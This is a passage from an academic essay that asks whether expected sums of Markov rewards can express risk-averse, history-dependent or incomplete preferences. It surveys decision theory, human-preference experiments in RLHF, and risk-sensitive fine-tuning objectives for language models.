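Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends people like Frieda. Hammond's argument assumes that she should treat her remaining options as if the rest of the lottery had never existed. Machina thinks a risk someone has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but still relevant. By the time she chooses, Frieda has borne an 89% chance of a million dollars in one problem and an 89% chance of nothing in the other. If this difference still matters to her, she can take the certain million in the first problem and the gamble in the second. She then follows her plan both times, so she has no reason to pay anyone to bind her to it.

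*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* argues that the case against Frieda fails however we understand her ends. If she values the gambles themselves, she is right to take the certain million when judged by the gamble in front of her now, and right to keep to her plan when judged by the whole lottery she started with. Neither standard requires her to do both. Moreover, if we let people value gambles in this way, we can't even criticize someone who likes certainty so much that they choose an option with a worse result in every possible case.

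If instead only outcomes matter to her, paying an unnecessary fee is a mistake, but she can avoid it by keeping to her plan, without changing her preferences. So the argument from exploitation is a good reason not to combine Allais's preferences with a habit of reconsidering at every step, but a weaker reason to give up the preferences themselves. Keeping to the plan has a practical drawback for an artificial agent, which may have to remember the odds of events that never occurred.

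Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, offers a theory of risk-averse preferences. In expected utility theory, choices depend on how good and how likely the outcomes are. Buchak adds a third component, the person's attitude to risk, which determines how much weight they give to a benefit they might not receive.

Buchak's example is a choice between a stable job with a utility of 4 and a job at a start-up. The start-up has a utility of 1 if it fails, 4 if it does moderately well, 6 if it does very well and 7 if it is a spectacular success, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.29 and 0.01. We can calculate its expected utility by starting with the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much:

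1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01

A cautious person might square the probabilities, which reduces the smaller ones most:

1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10

This person takes the stable job, although the start-up has a slightly higher expected utility. The same rule can produce Allais's preferences. If the utilities of winning nothing, a million and five million are 0, 1 and 1.5, then B has a higher value than A (1 versus 0.985), and C has a higher value than D (0.015 versus 0.012).

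In Buchak's theory, utilities measure only how good outcomes are, so someone can be averse to risk in utility without counting their caution twice. The double-counting objection therefore depends on accepting the von Neumann–Morgenstern account of utility, including its independence axiom.

Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains that Buchak's theory requires every possible improvement in an outcome to make a gamble better, though not necessarily in proportion to the improvement's probability. A strong penalty on variance fails this test, because an owner with that goal would turn down a chance of winning a point with no risk of loss. The average of the worst half of outcomes also fails, because it ignores improvements in the best half. Someone who accepts Buchak's defence of risk aversion still has reason to reject both criteria.

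Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin which suggests that concave utility functions do not fully account for plausible levels of risk aversion. For example, suppose someone with exponential utility refuses an even chance of winning £110 or losing £100. Their λ must then be at least about 0.0009 per pound, so they would also refuse an even chance of losing £800 or winning any amount, because their utility function levels off and no gain can make up for the loss. This is a problem for designers because exponential utility is the only kind of risk aversion about a total that Markov rewards can express. A λ large enough to make an agent mildly cautious about small bets may make it absurdly cautious about large ones.

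### Risk aversion that keeps independence

Abel and colleagues write in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the independence axiom rules out risk-sensitive objectives, and they give Allais's choices as the reason. The claim holds for Frieda's preferences, but not for owners who maximize the expected value of a concave function of a total, because those owners satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

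The arguments against Frieda don't apply to these owners. In the game with two coin flips, the owner with square-root utility still wants to follow the mixed policy when the time comes. An agent that remembers its total will keep to the plan anyway, so nobody can charge it for a commitment. Defending independence therefore doesn't help dismiss the simplest goals that Markov rewards can't express. A defender of the reward hypothesis would have to show that violating the fifth axiom is unreasonable.

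### Whether the steps should add up

One argument for adding up the steps is that each step should matter for its own sake. In the two-step test, both lotteries give each step the same chance of success, so someone who cares only about how each step goes has no reason to prefer either one. Harsanyi's theorem about groups also applies here if we treat the steps as the group's members. It shows that if a person is indifferent between two lotteries whenever each step has equally good prospects in both, their utility for the run must be a weighted sum of the utilities of the steps.

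The argument is persuasive if the steps affect different people. Suppose a clinic treats one patient on Monday and another on Tuesday, and each has an even chance of recovery. It makes no difference to either patient whether their outcomes always match or always differ. But the owner of the market stall pays the rent out of the combined takings from both days, so only the total matters, and it would be odd to ask the owner to judge each day separately.

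Convenience is another reason for adding rewards up. Abel and Ho observe that researchers have arguably chosen their rules for combining rewards to make value easy to compute. But ease of computation gives the stall's owner no reason to change their mind about the rent.

A better argument is that risk aversion about a total often makes little difference over a long run. Suppose each step independently brings in 0 or 1 with equal probability. The last column of the table shows the certain total that an owner with square-root utility would consider as good as the random total.

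| Steps | Mean total | Standard deviation | Equally good certain total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 50 | 5 | 49.87 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 4,999.87 |

For a single step, this owner would give up half of the average reward to avoid the risk. For 10,000 steps, they would give up about an eighth of a point out of an expected total of 5,000. They would accept a certain 0.4 points per step instead of the risky reward for one step, but not for a hundred. An agent that maximizes the expected total would serve them almost perfectly in the longer runs.

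Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* warns that people misinterpret the law of large numbers when they say that an insurance company reduces its risk by insuring more ships. Likewise, as the number of steps in the table grows from 100 to 10,000, the spread falls relative to the average, but the standard deviation rises from 5 to 50.

Samuelson also objected to people who refuse a favourable bet but agree to a long series of them. A hundred bets, each with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, gain $5,000 on average and lose money overall only about once in 2,300 times. But someone who would refuse a single such bet however much money they had would also refuse the hundredth, whatever had happened in the first ninety-nine. The ninety-ninth bet would then effectively be the last, so they would refuse it too, and so on back to the first.

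This argument doesn't apply to everyone who is averse to risk. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) shows that someone can refuse a single bet, accept a long series of such bets, and still be consistent with expected utility theory. The owner with square-root utility is an example, because they become more willing to take a coin flip as their total grows. An owner with exponential utility fits Samuelson's assumption exactly. With λ = 1, a coin flip for 0 or 1 is worth 0.38 points to them, and the value grows in proportion to the number of flips, reaching about 3,800 points for 10,000. This owner would choose a certain 0.4 points per step over the coin flips however long the run, giving up 1,000 points on average over 10,000 steps.

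Philosophers have had a similar debate about preferences that violate independence. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that if people judge whole courses of action instead of single choices, Buchak's theory recommends roughly what expected utility theory does. Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replies that such arguments do not defeat theories that allow for risk aversion. Much depends on the stakes, since many small choices can't average out one that matters more than all of them combined.

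The argument from the long run also assumes that the steps are independent. If one coin flip decides all 10,000 steps, the total is 0 or 10,000, and the owner with square-root utility would accept a guaranteed 2,500 instead. Even a correlation of 0.1 between any two steps raises the standard deviation of the total from 50 to about 1,580, and the standard deviation never falls below 31% of the mean, however many steps there are. A company whose delivery vans all run the same software has this kind of correlated risk, because one fault can stop every van at once.

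Ruinous outcomes are another exception. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* describes a coin flip that pays back three times the stake on heads and nothing on tails. Someone who cares only about their average wealth will stake everything they have each time. If they start with £1 and play ten rounds, they will have about £58 on average, but in 1,023 cases out of 1,024 they will have nothing. Although the coin flips are independent, the amount staked on each one depends on the earlier results, because a single loss leaves nothing to bet. Someone whose utility is the square root of their wealth would not stake everything even once.

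So whether a plain sum of rewards is a good approximation depends on the environment as well as the goal. The same stall owner could safely use risk-neutral rewards over a thousand ordinary market days, but not over the two days before the rent is due.

### Completeness and a single scale

Completeness requires a person to compare every pair of lotteries. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, by Abel and colleagues, questions whether every goal allows this. It cites the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. Happiness and justice might be impossible to compare in the same way, and so might a walk on the beach and breakfast. The paper adds that Robert Aumann criticized completeness in 1962 because it demands so much of the person who has the preferences.

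Suppose someone can't decide between the walk and the breakfast. If they were indifferent, adding £1 to the breakfast would make them prefer it. If they still can't decide with the extra £1, they have not ranked the two. No reward can represent this lack of ranking. If the walk and the breakfast have the same value, breakfast with £1 must have a higher one, and if their values differ, the reward already ranks them.

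A designer can still choose a reward that agrees with every preference the owner does have. An agent that maximizes it will never pick an option the owner considers worse than another available one. But the reward also ranks options between which the owner has no preference, and the agent gives those rankings the same weight as the rest. It may therefore give up something the owner values to replace a walk with a breakfast. One alternative is to keep several rewards with different exchange rates, and count an option as better only if it is better on all of them. The agent then needs another way to choose when the rewards rank the options differently, such as asking the owner.

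Abel and Ho's account of reward removes part of the difficulty. They argue that a reward of "7" has no meaning on its own and is notation for a preference between ways of behaving. Two reward functions, on this account, mean the same thing if they refer to the same preference.

Suppose a runner wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and adds a reward for beating the previous day's time. The best way to collect this reward is to slow down and speed up repeatedly. If the runner loses as much reward by slowing down as they gain by speeding up, the extra rewards cancel out and the best behaviour is the same as before. The runner may still receive a reward on Tuesday that the original goal didn't include, so we can't use Tuesday's reward to measure how much good Tuesday's run did.

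On this account, the numbers represent preferences the owner already has, so giving the walk and the breakfast the same number doesn't imply that they contain equal amounts of some common substance. This is a good answer to the worry that there is no natural unit for comparing the two. It doesn't help an owner who neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them, because there is then no ranking for the numbers to represent.

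A defender of the hypothesis might treat all these cases as human error. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have documented many ways people's behaviour departs from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so irrational behaviour doesn't show that the goal is irrational. A chess player who blunders still wants to win, and a reward for winning expresses that goal.

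This works for mistakes that people would correct if someone pointed them out. It is less convincing if Frieda understands independence and still prefers B and C, or if someone has thought carefully about happiness and justice and still can't rank them. In these cases, the departure from the axioms is part of what the person wants. Bowling and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem presumes all goals can be rationally expressed.

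## Human judgments and current training practice

There is some data relevant to whether people want things that an expected sum of rewards cannot express, because developers often infer a reward from people's choices instead of writing one down. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of trajectories, or short segments of them, and an algorithm searches for a reward that would explain their answers.

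Most such algorithms assume that people prefer the segment with the higher sum of Markov rewards, with some random error. If the sums are G₁ and G₂, the probability of choosing the first segment is 1/(1 + e^(−(G₁ − G₂))). For example, if G₁ is 2 higher than G₂, people would choose the first segment about 88% of the time.

### Outcomes or decisions

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compared this assumption with one based on regret, the amount by which a segment's decisions fall short of the best ones. Suppose a van gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its destination. One segment shows two steps towards the destination and the other two steps away from it. The rewards in each segment sum to −2, but the first has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because the van has wasted two steps and needs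 two more to get back. If people judge by regret, they should choose the first segment about 98% of the time.

Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van loses 1 or 2 per move depending on the road surface, earns 50 at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. Each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

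They gave both models the true rewards and measured how well each predicted people's answers, using a loss that is 0.69 for pure guessing and lower for better predictions. The loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, which is roughly like giving people's actual answers a probability of 54% and 57%. Neither model predicted individual answers well, although answers of "same" make both look worse than they are. With small sets of answers, the regret model more often led to a reward that produced near-optimal driving, but with about 180 or more, both models always did.

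When Knox and colleagues looked at pairs of segments with the same difference in summed reward, people still favoured the segment that left the van better placed. This shows that people consider where a segment leads as well as what it earns. It is not evidence against Markov rewards, because regret is calculated from the same Markov rewards. The experimenters also gave people the goal of making as much money as possible for the van.

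The experiment also does not test attitudes to risk, since nothing in the game happened by chance. In another example from the same paper, an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. Everyone ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so a test of risk attitudes also needs people's judgments of the decision to gamble. But if a risk-averse person disapproves of the gamble when the prize is 11, a regret-based algorithm will estimate that the prize is worth less than 10 to them. Because the algorithm treats their attitude to risk as part of the reward, even a good fit would not show that they were risk-neutral.

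In later experiments, people's answers also depended on the instructions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the same kind of delivery game. In one experiment, 39 people saw the summed reward of each segment, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. Seeing either one moved people's answers significantly towards the corresponding model. Training people to use one of the models, with 10 people in each group, had a similar effect.

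Changing only the question had a smaller effect. With 9 people in each group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making produced no significant change. In a version with tunnels that send the van to a random exit, with 10 people per group, neither of the new questions significantly changed how well answers fit its intended model.

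Without special training, people in these experiments tended to give answers that fit regret better, which supports the 2022 result. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explicitly set aside risk aversion, and even the tunnel experiment was not designed to measure it. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats summed reward and regret as the two mainstream models, so the choice between them remains open in current work.

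*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward. The algorithm then learns a "reward" of 0 for each best action and a negative number for every other action. Maximizing these numbers still produces the best policy in the original environment. In a new environment, the best actions may differ, so the numbers could be wrong.

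### Fitting rewards to the whole history

If people's judgments of one step depend on earlier steps, a history-dependent reward should fit them better. Kim, Park and colleagues tested this with simulated robots in *Preference Transformer* (2023). Their model calculates each reward from the segment so far and gives more weight to important moments. They compared it with a Markov reward and a simpler history-dependent reward based on an LSTM, a neural network that carries a summary of the past forward.

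The researchers themselves compared the segments, giving between 100 and 1,000 answers per task. They then trained agents on each learned reward and measured performance on the original task, averaging over eight runs.

| Tasks | Markov reward | LSTM reward | Preference Transformer | Original task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking through a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
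| Moving objects with a robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The new model did best on average in all three groups, but memory alone does not explain this. The LSTM reward also depends on history, yet with the robot arm it did worse than the Markov reward. The new model also performed well when a program generated the answers from a Markov reward, so part of its advantage may come from a network that learns more easily. Because the people judging the segments had also designed the model, the study is weak evidence of how the general public would answer.

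Kim and colleagues used 300 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do two backflips in a single jump. An agent with a Markov reward failed to learn this. The goal itself depends on the past, because the reward has to take into account how many times the robot has already turned.

In other cases it can be unclear whether the memory belongs to the goal. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two possibilities. The person judging the agent may notice something that the recorded state leaves out, such as whether the agent has picked up the key to a treasure. Or the person's mood or memory may affect how they judge what comes next. A designer would want to include the key in the state but might not want an agent to serve a bias in someone's memory. Early and colleagues showed that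 their method could recover hidden information of this kind, but they used artificial labels, so they did not test how often it affects people's judgments.

More recent work still looks for such effects. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) proposes that people who step in to correct a robot may have seen its behaviour improve to a peak and then get worse. The idea comes from the psychological finding that people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes human preferences as often non-Markovian, but also points out that most methods fit a single reward as if all the answers came from one consistent source. If half the labellers care about speed and half about smoothness, a single reward will fit badly even if each person's preference is a simple sum.

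Knox and colleagues excluded "can't tell" responses from the data their algorithm learned from, and Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, describe this as common practice. Discarding these answers makes people look closer to satisfying completeness than they are. Drago, Mussi and colleagues argue that someone who can't choose between a fast drive and a safe one may be reporting a real conflict between objectives. Their method lets people call two trajectories incomparable and learns a separate reward for each objective.

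### Caution in a driving simulator

To study risk directly, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, asked ten people to follow an erratic car in a driving simulator as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car did nothing, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. After a minute of practice, each person drove for one minute to train the models and another to test them.

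Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from what they do, usually assuming that they minimize an expected cost. Singh and colleagues instead allowed drivers to evaluate an uncertain cost Z as

ρ(Z) = max over q in Q of E_q[Z]

where Q is a set of probability distributions and E_q is the average under one of them. If Q contains only the true distribution, the driver is risk-neutral. Otherwise, the driver prepares for the worst distribution in the set. CVaR is one measure of this kind.

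Some people followed closely, while others stayed well back and often braked in advance. One very cautious driver kept about six car lengths behind on average. The risk-sensitive model predicted this driver's behaviour about 22% better than the risk-neutral one. Under that model, the driver acted as if the leading car would brake with a probability between about 0.5 and 0.85, when the true probability was 0.3. Suppose the outcome where the leading car brakes has a cost of 10 and any other outcome has a cost of 0. The true expected cost is then 3, but this driver would treat it as 8.5. Overall, Singh and colleagues found that the risk-sensitive model matched people's behaviour more accurately, especially when a collision was possible.

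However, the drivers did not know the probabilities. Someone who cared only about the average cost would also stay well back if they overestimated the chance of braking. People may also dislike not knowing the odds, which is different from disliking a known risk. A Markov reward can also include a large penalty for a crash, which can make an agent cautious. The experiment is good evidence that a risk-neutral model with the same cost features predicts some drivers' behavior poorly, but it does not rule out a reward that expresses what they wanted.

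### Scoring a whole response

For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). Developers usually give a single reward for the finished response. This reward is already history-dependent, because it can depend on every token in the response. For example, if a good answer must state its assumptions and then stay consistent with them, the grader can check both.

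The Markov limit therefore matters much less here. The possible texts form a tree, so even Markov rewards can produce any utility. Skalse and Abate object that relying on this requires the designer to know the environment in detail, but their objection has less force when the same grader can read a response to any prompt. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most RLHF for language models treats a response as a single step, which largely removes the differences between models of human comparisons.

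The standard objective is still an average. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives it as

J(θ) = E[R(y)]

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, y is a response to a randomly chosen prompt, and R(y) is its score. In mathematics, a program often gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) uses the same objective and separates it into an average over problems and an average over responses to each problem.

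This makes training risk-neutral in the score. Suppose one medical assistant always gives advice that scores 6, while another gives advice that scores 10 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 7. A developer who prefers the reliable assistant can replace each score with its square root. The averages are then 2.45 and 2.21, so the reliable assistant ranks higher. Because the grader scores the whole response, the developer can express any expected utility of its quality by transforming the score, but not criteria that violate independence, such as CVaR.

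When the only scores are 0 and 1, applying an increasing utility function to them does not change the ranking, because the option with the higher chance of success still has the higher expected utility.

### Training for the best or worst responses

Since 2025, several papers have proposed replacing the average as the training objective. To see how the objectives differ, suppose a model can answer a prompt in two ways. The steady way always scores 0.5, and the variable way scores 0 or 1 with equal probability.

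| Objective for one prompt | Formula | Steady | Variable | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | E[R] | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neutral |
| Best of k attempts, k = 4 | E[max(R₁, …, R_k)] | 0.5 | 0.94 | Seeks risk |
| Exponential, β = 2 | (1/β) log E[e^(βR)] | 0.5 | 0.72 | Seeks risk |
| Exponential, β = −2 | (1/β) log E[e^(βR)] | 0.5 | 0.28 | Avoids risk |
| CVaR, worst half | Average of the worst half of scores | 0.5 | 0 | Avoids risk |

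*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) trains models to improve the best of several attempts. It reports that this keeps their answers more varied and helps them solve more problems. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) traces the idea to earlier research on repeated trials in a simulator and proposes a way to make the training more stable.

A developer who trains for the best score among k attempts is still maximizing expected reward, with all k attempts treated as one long trajectory and the best score as its reward. This objective matches how the attempts will be used if a program will check them and keep the best, but it differs from what users care about if they will see only one attempt.

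The difference can be large. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each 40% of the time. With one attempt per problem, the first model solves 50% and the second 40%. With four attempts, the first still solves 50%, but the second solves 87%. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how training a model to succeed within several attempts can make it less likely to succeed in one. If the model solves a problem with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A small increase in p raises that probability by about k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times as much. For k = 4, this factor is about 2.9 when p is 0.1 but only 0.004 when p is 0.9. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems, and changes that help with those may harm performance on easy ones.

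The exponential objective can be adjusted more gradually. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a positive β to encourage exploration. As β approaches 0, the objective approaches the average score, and as β grows, it approaches the highest score. Here too, the risk-seeking is mainly a means of finding better answers, so it doesn't show that the developers would want a finished model to gamble.

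Risk-averse objectives usually have a different purpose. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses CVaR to reduce rare but very toxic or negative responses. Its experiments covered three text-generation tasks with two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. The resulting models were more cautious with toxic or negative prompts and also performed better on average over all prompts than models trained with ordinary RLHF. Risk-neutral training is supposed to maximize this average, so the improvement suggests that CVaR also helped the learning process.

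*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) writes this kind of objective as the average over prompts x of

CVaR_α(G(x, Y))

where Y is a random response, G is its score after a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and α is the fraction of worst responses that count. Calculating CVaR separately for each prompt makes a difference. If α is one half and a model solves a problem 40% of the time, its worst half consists entirely of failures, so raising the rate to 45% earns nothing. Unlike the best-of-k objective, this criterion ignores small improvements on the hardest problems. A developer who worries about a few dangerous prompts would have to take the worst cases across prompts as well.

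*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) instead applies a measure of risk at each token, with the aim of improving responses while limiting how far the model drifts from its original behaviour. A response may contain hundreds of tokens, so caution at each one can add up to much more caution about the whole response, as with the ten coin flips.

Risk-seeking and risk-averse objectives can both help exploration, probably because they concern different risks. Rewarding the best of several attempts is risk-seeking within a problem but makes hard problems matter more. *RiskPO* (2025) replaces the average with a risk measure called MVaR and groups several questions into a bundle. It calls this objective risk-averse and reports that it strengthens exploration and keeps the model's answers from becoming too uniform. Giving more weight to low-scoring bundles also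 directs training towards hard problems.

*CurveRL* (2026) argues that no single utility is best for training, because the choice reflects the designer's attitude to risk. The choice does affect how imperfect models rank, but the best possible model may be the same under every utility. If the score depends only on the prompt and the response, always giving a highest-scoring response is optimal under every objective in the table. All the risk then comes from the model's own random choice of words, which a perfect model could eliminate. In practice, limited learning and penalties for changing the model prevent this. Even for a perfect agent, the best behavior can depend on the objective if the agent invests money or negotiates with people, because the results of its actions are then uncertain.

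### How often the limits matter

The improvements reported for language models are in problems solved, variety or toxicity. They show that optimizing something other than average reward can help training, but not that the developers' goals are ones expected reward cannot express. The experiments with people provide evidence about human judgments, but they do not compare agents trained for goals that expected reward can express with agents trained for goals it cannot.

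None of these studies measures how often a designer's real goal is inexpressible. Abel and colleagues estimated how often randomly generated tasks are inexpressible, but nobody had wanted an agent to do those tasks. A more informative study would ask designers to choose between lotteries over trajectories with known odds, such as the matched and alternating lotteries in the two-step test. It would also have to check whether designers kept to their choices after someone explained the axioms, and whether adding a running total to the state would make those choices expressible.

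Researchers could measure how much a mismatch matters by training one agent with the best reward the designer can find and another directly for the designer's goal, then asking the designer to rank the results. The invented examples suggest the loss could vary widely. In the game with two coin flips, an agent that forgets the first result loses only about 1% of the utility it could have achieved. At the market stall, a program that is indifferent between the two plans might choose the worse one and lose 29%.
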